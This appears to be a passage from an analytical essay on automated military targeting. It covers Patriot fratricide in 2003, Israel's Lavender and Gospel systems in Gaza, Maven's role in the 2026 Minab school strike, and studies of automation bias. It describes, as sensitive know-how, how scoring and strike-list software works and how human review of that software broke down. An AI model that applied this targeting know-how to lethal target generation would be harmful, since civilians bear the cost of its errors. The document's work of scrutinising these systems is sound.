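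The evidence that these changes worked is weak. The Army prepared test crews until the summer of 2006, then tested new Patriot software meant to correct many of the faults exposed in Iraq. Simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". Hawley's team had warned that the crews were completing training events without reaching the required standard. The Army's evaluators found that Army training did not prepare operators well enough for the new software, and the Pentagon's testing director reached the same conclusion after a later test.

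Hawley's team and the Air Defense School also tried a different kind of course, in which experts coached crews through difficult scenarios. The results were good, and units were allowed to buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method. In 2017 Hawley reported that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

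The withdrawal of firing authority in 2003 coincided with an end to the shootdowns. But Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to intercept, so the rule's drawback never became apparent. Hawley notes that there is often too little time to get permission from the Air Force before intercepting such a missile.

### The decision to switch to automatic

Delay can also lead to deaths. In 1991 a timing error in Patriot's software prevented it from intercepting a Scud, which hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. If several missiles arrive together, a crew that must approve each shot may not have time to engage them all. Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks such attacks clearly require a high level of automation, and that operators who interfere too much can also cause a failure. On this view, the meaningful human decision is when to switch the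 system to automatic. Directive 3000.09's exemption for supervised defences relies on similar reasoning about time.

Simple arithmetic supports limiting automatic mode to actual attacks, because a setting that makes sense during a raid can be reckless at other times. Suppose that leaving Patriots on automatic leads to the loss of one friendly aircraft in every 20,000 flights, roughly the rate in 2003. The expected loss is about two aircraft over a month with 41,000 flights, and 0.001 during a ten-minute missile raid with 20 friendly aircraft in the air. These estimates are crude, because a jet with a dead transponder descending towards a battery is in far more danger than the average flight.

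Requiring human approval for each shot would not end such mistakes either. Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that at least one fighter jet, not a Patriot battery, was thought to be responsible. Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026) reports that an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December.

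If the choice of mode is the main human decision, the person making it needs to know how many friendly aircraft are nearby, whether their transponders work and what the enemy is likely to fire. Everyone who can order a launcher to "ready" also needs to know which mode it is in. In 2003 the tactical director apparently did not have the mode in mind. Decisions made well before the final minute mattered as much. Planners could have routed returning aircraft away from the batteries, and engineers could have narrowed the definition of an anti-radiation missile to fit the weapons Iraq had.

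## Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The Gospel and Lavender are Israeli decision-support systems that journalists made public during the war in Gaza, which began after the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. The Gospel proposes buildings to strike. Lavender reportedly scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. A person still had to approve each strike, but Israeli officers and the Israeli military disagree about how much that person checked.

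Most public detail about Lavender comes from Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call that relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Abraham later made a documentary named after the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, write that they interviewed 24 soldiers for it over three years. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the claims both times, and its replies to the film are more specific than its 2024 statement.

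### How the two systems work

Israel built its targeting software because it had too few targets. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* describes a directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts whose job was to fill a "bank" of targets before a war started. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) reportedly helps them by combining drone footage, intercepted calls and records of people's movements, and proposing places to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the IDF, said in 2023 that the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and the software had produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. Another program, Fire Factory, helps plan the air strikes, according to IEMed (2025).

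The IDF said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, notes that this was more than twice the total for the 51-day war of 2014. The 15,000 figure covers all targets, including any that analysts found without software.

The lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak published a paper on Lavender in June 2026. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), they say that Lavender gives everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, using a method called positive-unlabelled learning. Engineers start with a few people whom intelligence officers have confirmed as militants, and a much larger group whose status nobody has confirmed. The software finds what the known militants have in common, such as their contacts, movements and payments, and scores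 everyone else by how closely they resemble those militants.

This method suits an intelligence agency, which has a list of known militants but no list of confirmed civilians. But without confirmed civilians in the data, engineers can't count false positives, so they need either strong assumptions or people to check separately. Resemblance to known militants can also mislead, because a militant's brother phones many of the same people, and a police officer who works for the Hamas government may visit many of the same buildings.

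The IDF told the Guardian in 2024 that it does not use AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", and that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. This is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture in Tel Aviv, reported by the Guardian, in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described using machine learning to find unknown members of a group from a few known ones. However, he was talking about the 2021 war, so the lecture does not show how officers used Lavender after October 2023.

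### From a score to a strike

Before the war began in October 2023, a high score from Lavender would probably not have led to a strike on a man's home, even if he was a junior fighter. According to Fortune (2024), the army had allowed assassinations only of people whom officers had thoroughly assessed and found to be senior Hamas operatives. Abraham's sources said that the army then began treating every member of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad the same way as those senior operatives. Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people.

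The IDF maintains that its legal policy did not change, because the law of war allows attacks on any member of an organised armed group. It also said the database is not a list of people it has confirmed as eligible for attack. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the military repeated this in October 2026, this time using the name Lavender.

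According to Abraham, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked several hundred of the people Lavender had marked and found that about 90 percent had a link to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

The man's name would then go to an officer. One source, who called himself a "stamp of approval", said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. At that speed, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour shifts. The source said he mostly confirmed that the person was male, which he could do by listening to a recording of the voice. The armed wings have no women, so a woman's voice meant the software had made a mistake. This check would not catch a male teacher with the same name as a fighter, or a man who had bought a fighter's old phone.

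IDF directives require much more than this. Analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own rules. An intelligence official also told the Washington Post, in a report carried by the NZ Herald, that an officer must approve any recommendation from the software. The two accounts can both be true, because a directive can require a full examination while an officer with dozens of names to clear that day spends 20 seconds on each. The IDF has described its rules in some detail but has not published figures for how long the examinations took or how many names analysts rejected.

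Abraham reported that the army tracked marked people with a program called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted officers when one of them entered the family home, and that the air force often bombed the house at night. The sources said that homes were the easiest places to find people. The IDF "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. This denial is narrow, since an army could attack men mainly at home without having a policy to kill that many people there.

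Officers also had to estimate how many civilians would die. According to Abraham's sources, in the first weeks they could accept 15 to 20 civilian deaths for a junior operative and, in several cases, more than 100 for a senior commander. The estimate could be crude. If the army thought half of a neighbourhood had fled, the software counted a house that normally held ten people as holding five, even though the house might have been empty or full of relatives from another part of the city.

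The IDF answered in 2024 that it assesses the expected harm and military advantage for each target individually, using several methods. In October 2026 it added that its directives had never given "automatic authorization" for strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk, such as 20 for a junior operative or 200 for a senior commander.

The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, an article sympathetic to the military, says that the IDF sometimes sets a figure for acceptable civilian deaths per Hamas official but never means it to lead to automatic approval. The New York Times had reported in December 2024 that an order from the first day of the war let officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. Together, these reports are decent evidence that the numbers existed. The remaining dispute is over whether officers treated them as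 limits within which they still had to weigh each case, or as automatic permission.

The strike might come hours after the man entered the house, and Abraham's sources said he had sometimes left by then. The IDF says it does assess the results of its strikes, and that these assessments have led it to review hundreds of incidents.

### What the 90 percent measured

The sample check was a kind of audit, and better than none. With several hundred cases, sampling error would shift the result by only a few percentage points. If the 90 percent accuracy rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them had no real link to an armed group.

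But the staff checked only whether a person was linked to Hamas, and a reviewer must know more than that before approving a strike. Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police officers, clerks and rescue workers. Abraham quotes a source who worked with Lavender's developers and was troubled that they had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the staff used the same loose definition when checking the sample, they would have counted a rescue worker as a correct result, although the law protects rescue workers as civilians.

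Even when the target is a confirmed fighter, someone has to judge whether a strike would be proportionate. The sample check couldn't help with that, because the number of other people in the house changes from night to night. Stop Killer Robots also points out that attackers must presume a person is a civilian when in doubt. That rule is hard to reconcile with approving a whole list in which one name in ten is known to be wrong, unless someone then examines each name properly.

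The result also applied only to the threshold in use at the time. One of Abraham's sources said that the number of marked people kept changing with the definition of an operative, and that when the army broadened it, the software began to mark police officers and civil defence staff. As an invented example, suppose 20,000 people score above 80 and 90 percent of them are militants, which leaves 2,000 errors. Commanders want more targets, so they lower the threshold to 70 and add 15,000 people who resemble known militants less closely. If only 60 percent of them are militants, the list gains 6,000 errors. It is now 77 percent accurate and contains 8,000 people who are not militants, though nobody has changed the software. Officers who remember the 90 percent figure would trust the longer list too much.

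Each change to the threshold therefore requires a new sample. There is no public evidence that the army took one each time, or that it repeated the check as people in Gaza fled south, swapped phones and moved in with relatives, which would have changed the data Lavender used.

### Bad software or permissive rules

Some of the reported harm came from the software. Lavender marked people who shared a name or nickname with a militant or had acquired a militant's phone. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza, including Lavender and the Gospel, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

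People made the other choices when they decided to pursue junior fighters at home, set the number of civilian deaths that officers could accept, and cut the review to a few seconds. A perfect version of Lavender would have changed none of those rules. In an invented example, 100 strikes on homes each kill five civilians in the target's household, and ten of the strikes are aimed at the wrong man. Counting those ten men, 510 civilians die. With perfect software and the same rules, the army would carry out only the 90 strikes on real militants, which would still kill 450 civilians. Ending the errors would save 60 people, or 12 percent. That share would change little with a different number of deaths per house, and the rules matter more than the error rate whenever each strike kills several bystanders.

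The effects of the software and the rules are harder to separate when it comes to the scale of the attacks. A policy of attacking every junior fighter would have had little effect if analysts had needed days to find each one. Ben Daniel argues that AI gave Israel's leaders the means to carry out their intent. He retells an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff said that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. When told that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, Netanyahu reportedly answered that he did not care about targets and wanted buildings brought down.

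The story fits Ben Daniel's argument that demand for targets came before the software's output. It also weakens his claim that the destruction required AI, because a government willing to bomb without approved targets could have done a lot of damage with no software. The software more plausibly enabled thousands of separate strikes on named people, each with its own approval.

The IDF draws the opposite conclusion. It told the Washington Post that these tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate. This could be true of each strike, for example if better intelligence led a pilot to the right house, but the total number of deaths could still rise because there were so many more strikes.

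### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*NAZA* added witnesses and some new claims. Officers said they knew in advance how many civilians a strike would probably kill, and that picking up the phrase "daddy's home" on a child's phone was enough to trigger an attack. Abraham told Reuters that the expected number of civilian deaths could reach 500, according to The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' documentary premieres in Venice with Gaza war claims*. The IDF denies ever planning or approving a strike with an expected toll close to that.

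The 24 interviews are weaker confirmation of the 2024 report than they seem. Abraham and Szor write that they had published some of the testimony in earlier investigations, so the two groups of witnesses probably overlap. The Guardian's 2024 story also drew on Abraham's sources. The New York Times report on the order to accept up to 20 civilian deaths is better corroboration because its reporters did their own investigation.

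The IDF has changed its argument against the witnesses. On 11 September 2026 it said that nobody could verify whether they had served in the military at all. Two weeks later a military official told i24NEWS (*IDF*, 2026) that targeting has seven stages and that the interviewees had all served in the first, with no access to the rest. This objection is stronger, because an intelligence officer who clears a name in 20 seconds may never learn that a lawyer or a commander later rejected the strike. The Jerusalem Post also reports that air force crews sometimes diverted missiles in flight when civilians appeared. But one officer in the film says that he himself gave the clearance to bomb families he was listening to, which suggests that he was not confined to the first stage.

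Senior military officers also debated whether the software's recommendations received enough scrutiny, according to Washington Post reporting summarised by The Jerusalem Post in December 2024.

Legal scholars have mostly been critical. In *The use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the law of targeting*, Andersin (2025) examines Lavender alongside facial recognition, and her summary for the Lieber Institute describes the result as an erosion of civilian protection. Woodcock and Rehak go further, arguing that using such software leads to systematic violations of the law. Their case is persuasive if Lavender worked as Abraham's sources described, but neither they nor any other independent researcher has been able to inspect it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judges that the military used AI more for speed than accuracy, but concedes that nobody can fully verify the claims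 without access to the IDF's systems.

The total number of deaths is less disputed than it was. Gaza's health ministry had recorded more than 72,000 by February 2026, and Ben Daniel cites reports that Israeli military officials had accepted a figure of around 70,000 in January. Those totals include fighters, and they don't show how many people died because Lavender marked the wrong man. The 37,000 names, the 90 percent and the 20 seconds still come only from anonymous officers. The IDF could test most of these claims by comparing its records of scores and approval times with what it later learned about the people it killed.

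## Maven and the Minab school strike of 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, during lessons. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Minab's prosecutor counted 156. Early reports gave higher figures, such as "at least 175" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in March.

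The school building had once been part of a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and the US target database still listed it that way. The mistake therefore began with people who did not correct an old record, and it could have happened without an image-recognition program confusing a school with a barracks. But the record then passed through the Maven Smart System along with those of other possible targets, and people close to the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry have said that staff trusted Maven too much.

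### How Maven produces a strike list

Maven, made by Palantir, combines data from satellites, drones, radars, other sensors and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a "program of record", a status meant to secure its funding. By then Maven had supported almost all US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus.

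Staff plan strikes in Maven by clicking and dragging items on a screen. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that the software can suggest targets, help rank them, and help work out the fuel and munitions for each strike. Senior officials confirmed much of this. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that they said the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

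The role of the language models inside Maven is less clear. In Albergotti's account, models such as Claude scan and summarise documents, and Maven takes in some of the results. But The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A suggestion narrows an officer's choice much more than a summary does. In either role, a model working from a file that wrongly described a school as a naval base would probably have repeated the error.

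Maven's reported capacity has risen from about 1,000 targets a day to about 5,000. According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. If an analyst needed half an hour to check each target against a fresh satellite image and public sources, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or 63 analysts working one eight-hour shift each. Checking 5,000 would take 313 analysts. An army that speeds up only target production therefore has to find many more reviewers or check each target less thoroughly.

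Time pressure does not fully explain the Minab strike. A Patriot crew in 2003 had a minute at most to decide, but the base at Minab was a fixed site that had probably been on an American target list for years, so staff could have checked it long before the war.

### The record, the imagery and the analyst's note

The school building was once part of the base. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that it had been fenced off between 2013 and 2016, Defense One (2026) reported. Commercial satellite images suggest that the walls and separate entrances were finished by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

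None of this reached the official target database, MIDB. The system dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates, according to The Decoder, which cites a Los Angeles Times report. The Defense Intelligence Agency is supposed to replace it with a more automated system but is years behind schedule. GAO, Congress's auditor, had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Officials reviewed the Minab building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

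The imagery was also old. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that it was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. If that is right, it was taken after the walls went up and after the 2018 image that showed a playground, so someone who examined it closely might still have recognized a school. The age of the imagery is therefore only part of the explanation, and nobody may have examined it to check whether the site was still a base.

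In 2019 one analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the target database, and the remarks never reached the people who assembled the strike. According to The Decoder, at least two intelligence databases have never had such a link.

This is the most frustrating failure of the series, because a human reviewer had done the job properly seven years before the strike. An officer approving the strike in 2026 had no way of seeing the reviewer's note. Software drawing on the same database would also have missed it, unless it was connected to the analyst's tool in some other way.

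### The checks just before the strike

Several people could still have stopped the strike after the false record entered the war plan. Under US doctrine, staff can request target vetting, an optional check of whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for the opening day of a campaign. US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters that ran the war, reviewed its targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether it requested vetting.

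Reviewers would normally have looked at the targets again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they noticed an anomaly, Albergotti reports, they usually requested a closer look at the site with software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel. Comparing images is a good way to find a new wall, so it is odd that this was done only after a person had already spotted something wrong. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had requested the comparison for Minab.

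O'Connor lists ignored warnings among the causes that US officials have given to the press. Staff had reportedly been told to re-verify old intelligence, which is hard to do when much of the database is old. In Syria in the mid-2010s, target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years out of date, so the age of the Minab entry would not have made it stand out. A rule that automatically removed any target not verified in the past two years would have been much harder to ignore.

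Torpey reports that the Pentagon's specialists in preventing civilian harm did not review the Minab site before the missiles were launched either. The Pentagon hired about 166 people for this work after 2022, but by the time of the war it had fewer than 20, and CENTCOM's own group had shrunk from ten people to one.

One person could not have checked the opening list thoroughly. Even at one minute per target, a thousand targets would take almost 17 hours. The former team of ten could have spent half an hour on each target and finished in 50 hours per person, a little over a working week. Those checks could have included a search on Google Maps.

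The last check was human approval. Defense One notes that Pentagon policy still requires people to select all targets, so someone presumably approved this one, but the Pentagon has not said who. That person may have seen a database entry, an image and a recommendation from Maven that all pointed to a military site. These would have looked like separate confirmations, but the recommendation relied on the entry. The Patriot crews who shot down an F/A-18 in 2003 had a similar problem when several screens showed the same nonexistent missile.

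Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The approval rule seems to have been followed at Minab, but it did not prevent the strike.

### How the explanations changed

President Trump gave the first explanation on 7 March, when he told reporters that Iran had hit its own school. He offered no evidence. The next day the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school, and ProPublica noted that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks.

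By 11 March the New York Times had obtained the military investigators' preliminary finding that CENTCOM had fired on coordinates from an outdated database entry. Investigators could establish this quickly by comparing the missile's coordinates with the entry, without working out what officers had seen in Maven or why nobody had objected.

Much of the public argument was about Claude, because Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon days before the war. Baker (2026) complained in *Kill Chain* that the targeting had run on Maven and that nobody was arguing about Maven. This was a fair criticism of the coverage but slightly overstated, because that same month more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what role Maven and other AI tools had played in identifying the school. He has not answered publicly.

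In an article of 18 March, Albergotti blamed the thousands of human analysts who build target lists. Albergotti wrote that they had missed changes in the satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. The article argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search could have prevented it.

The article's sources were former military officials and people familiar with "aspects of the bombing campaign". They knew how CENTCOM usually selects targets, and much of the article describes what "would have" happened. The article is therefore good evidence that the error predated Maven's role in the war. But it is weak evidence about how staff used Maven in the final days, so Albergotti was too quick to declare the speculation about AI wrong.

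Defense One drew a different lesson from the same preliminary finding, arguing that Maven had let the targeting process move faster than people could validate each step. This was a plausible inference from the result, but nobody had yet described how the staff had behaved.

Bloomberg reported on 18 September that officials involved in the internal review described three failures: bad intelligence, outdated imagery and too much reliance on Maven. Staff had entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and the system returned it as a recommended target for day one. Work on the target list that had once taken hours took minutes. Some users expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though Torpey adds that it is unclear why they did.

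This is an unusual kind of automation bias. The Israeli officers who used Lavender reportedly accepted its scores too easily, whereas some of CENTCOM's staff seem to have trusted Maven to do a check it was never set up to do. Maven had ranked a site that the database already described as military, so its recommendation contained no new evidence about what the building was. An officer who believed that Maven had also looked for contradictions would have been reassured by the recommendation.

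Palantir told Bloomberg that it was "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. But after the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the features had already caught some anomalies. Maven could apparently have run such checks before the Minab strike, but nobody had made sure that it did.

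The officials behind the September account had better access than anyone who had spoken before, but they also had reasons to be selective. Blaming a contractor's software takes some of the blame off the officers who used it and the agencies that supplied the data. Palantir has the opposite incentive, and several former senior officers now work there.

According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which is critical of the administration, Bloomberg reported on 15 October that the nearly finished report itself gave the same three causes. That is stronger evidence than the opinion of some of the people involved, though it still depends on unnamed sources.

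The March and September accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. The first explains how a school came to be on the list, and the second explains why it stayed there. The simplest reading of the evidence is that both are true. People made the original error, and Maven then moved it quickly into the opening strikes and made some of the staff too confident in it.

It is unknown whether the school would have survived without Maven. A staff working more slowly from the same database could have made the same mistake, as American forces did in earlier wars. But they might also have planned fewer strikes for the first day and left out a minor naval site, or spent some of the extra hours examining that site.

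### The unpublished inquiry

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, officials told Bloomberg. The military had opened a formal investigation by 12 March, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported. The investigators sent their findings to CENTCOM in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the later delay arose because the failures went back years and involved many possible missteps that needed further examination.

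Other officials doubt that much was examined. In July CNN reported that nobody had ordered the standard intelligence review, and quoted an official as saying that CENTCOM had "locked down the investigation". Members of Congress demanded the findings that same month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

In May, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, promised to make the findings public once the inquiry was complete. By then he had acknowledged that the inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November. The report had been nearly finished for months. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had not yet released the findings.

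In its own report, published in September, the UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission said that the school was "clearly identifiable" and that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the missiles had hit the building they were aimed at, which rules out a stray shot meant for the base next door.

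The mission was well placed to judge what the building looked like and where the missiles landed, but not what American officers knew. It wrote to Washington three times and received no reply, so its finding that those officers were aware of a substantial risk must rest largely on inference. Its conclusions are not legally binding. The White House dismissed them as "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave them no credibility, but neither offered another account of the strike.

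Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", whoever or whatever made the decision. US forces continued to use Maven after Minab and hit thousands more targets in the following weeks. If other records were as old as the one for the school, those strikes may include mistakes that nobody has looked for. The Minab strike led to an investigation because so many children died in one place and the evidence was on video. A strike on an empty clinic that the database still listed as a barracks might not have led to one.

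### Is the institution to blame?

The law professor Rebecca Crootof thinks the argument about AI misses the main cause. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, published in April, Crootof (2026) compares Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the other killed ten civilians in 2021. Crootof argues that in both strikes, operators interpreted ambiguous information as confirming that the target was legitimate.

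Crootof accepts that AI makes such mistakes happen faster and more often, and that it introduces new ones. But an institution can manage most of those risks if it designs the whole process carefully and uses AI only where it is appropriate. Putting a person in the loop does not achieve this, because people tend to trust automated systems too much, a tendency known as automation bias. In 1988, for example, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people after the ship's combat system had marked it as a fighter jet, although other data on board contradicted the label.

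According to Crootof, the Pentagon had been building a better process. Its 2022 plan on civilian harm drew on experts who had studied more than 2,000 incidents and found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm cases in Afghanistan. The plan included instructions to use AI to reduce the danger. Under Hegseth, the Pentagon then scrapped the policies and eliminated the related posts. Crootof concludes that the United States already has the tools to prevent such strikes but lacks the commitment to use them.

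Most of what has come out since April supports this. Officials, not an algorithm, left the databases unconnected, made vetting optional and cut CENTCOM's civilian-harm team to one person. Even the overreliance on Maven is partly an institutional failure, because someone should have taught the staff what the software did not check. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career for two decades, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

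Shanahan's complaint also weakens one part of Crootof's argument. If the decline began two decades ago, the cuts under Hegseth cannot be the whole explanation. The Minab entry was already wrong when the analyst noticed the changes in 2019, and it stayed wrong while the civilian-harm programme was at full strength. The programme's specialists were not there to maintain the target database. They might well have caught the school in a review of the opening list, but the claim that the Pentagon already had the tools it needed is too generous, because its targeting system still relied on MIDB.

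Crootof also separates the institution from the AI more sharply than the later evidence supports. Maven is now part of how the institution works, and it affects how many targets a commander can plan for on the first day, how long staff spend on each one, and what they assume somebody else has checked. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that because software combines so much of the intelligence, a design flaw can easily have outsized effects. Staff working from a paper list would not have expected an automatic warning about stale records.

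The accounts of Minab suggest that the Pentagon needs to correct its data, hire back reviewers who have the authority to remove a target, and plan no more strikes than those reviewers can check. Connecting its databases would be enough if old data were the only problem. Going back to slower planning without correcting the data would leave the same false records in place for the next war.

Crootof doubts that the law will create much pressure, because nobody should be criminally liable if nobody acted wilfully, and victims of an accident in war have no dependable route to compensation. Crootof wants a mechanism to compensate them and hold governments to account even where there was no crime. The UN mission later judged the Minab strike worse than an accident, but it cannot force the United States to pay or publish anything.

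The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software that automatically compares targets with services such as Google Maps and sends anomalies to a person. This would probably have caught the school in Minab, and it could apply the same check to every target on the list. Lewis thinks such features are rare because armed forces seldom ask for them. But the software would miss a clinic that appears on no public map, and a reviewer who knows it has already searched for schools and clinics may be less inclined to look for them.

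## Experiments on how people review machine advice

Most of what the public knows about the people who reviewed targets in Gaza and Iran comes from unnamed officers. Experimenters can be more exact, because they choose which advice is wrong and count how often people accept it. Their results vary widely. In one pair of experiments, people usually abandoned their own answer when a robot disagreed at random. In another study, Israeli military personnel trusted software less than they trusted human analysts.

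### Tests on the general public

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. Horowitz is a former official whose Pentagon office revised Directive 3000.09. Each participant practised on five images, then had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten more in which parts of the aircraft were hidden. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

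Participants switched their answers about 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a modest amount and 16 percent for those with the most. This fits the researchers' theory that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. But some of the advice was right, so switching was not always a mistake. Participants had also identified only about half of the practice images correctly, no better than guessing, so many had good reason to accept help.

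*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond to a robot's advice in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with enemy or ally symbols. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked enemy or ally. The robot, which had introduced itself as fallible, agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants then chose whether to fire a missile, having been reminded that mistakes could kill children.

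In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their answer 58.3 percent of the time when the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 percent before the advice to 53.8 percent after a disagreement. In the second, with 423 people online, participants reversed their answer 67.3 percent of the time, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent. When the robot happened to agree, people who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although the agreement gave them no new information.

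Participants had some reason to defer to the robot. In the second experiment they rated it as better at the task than themselves, and nobody told them after each round who had been right, so they could not discover that its advice was worthless. The experiments show how people respond to machine advice when they are unsure and have no other evidence.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, most of them unrelated to war. It measured differences in standard deviations so that results from different tests could be compared. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

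The average combines two opposite effects. When the human was better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a human made the result 0.54 worse than the AI alone. In one set of tests, the AI scored 73 percent both at classifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People scored 81 percent on the birds without help and 90 percent with the AI's help. On the reviews they scored 55 percent without help and 69 percent with it, still below the AI's own score. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine.

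### Soldiers, cadets and doctors

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the aircraft test with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong, the cadets had a predicted 8.3 percent chance of following it, compared with 18.2 percent for the public. The cadets also switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested. The researchers count this as good calibration, though in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

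Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 percent of the time. That figure is doubtful because it should cover only cases where the AI contradicted the participant, but the 516 trials counted for the cadets nearly equal the total number of easier rounds in which they received AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524). In many of the supposed rejections, the cadet may have already had the right answer and kept it.

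Rejecting a machine's correct output can kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane before the crew fired. Crootof, however, uses the same incident as an example of trusting the machine too much.

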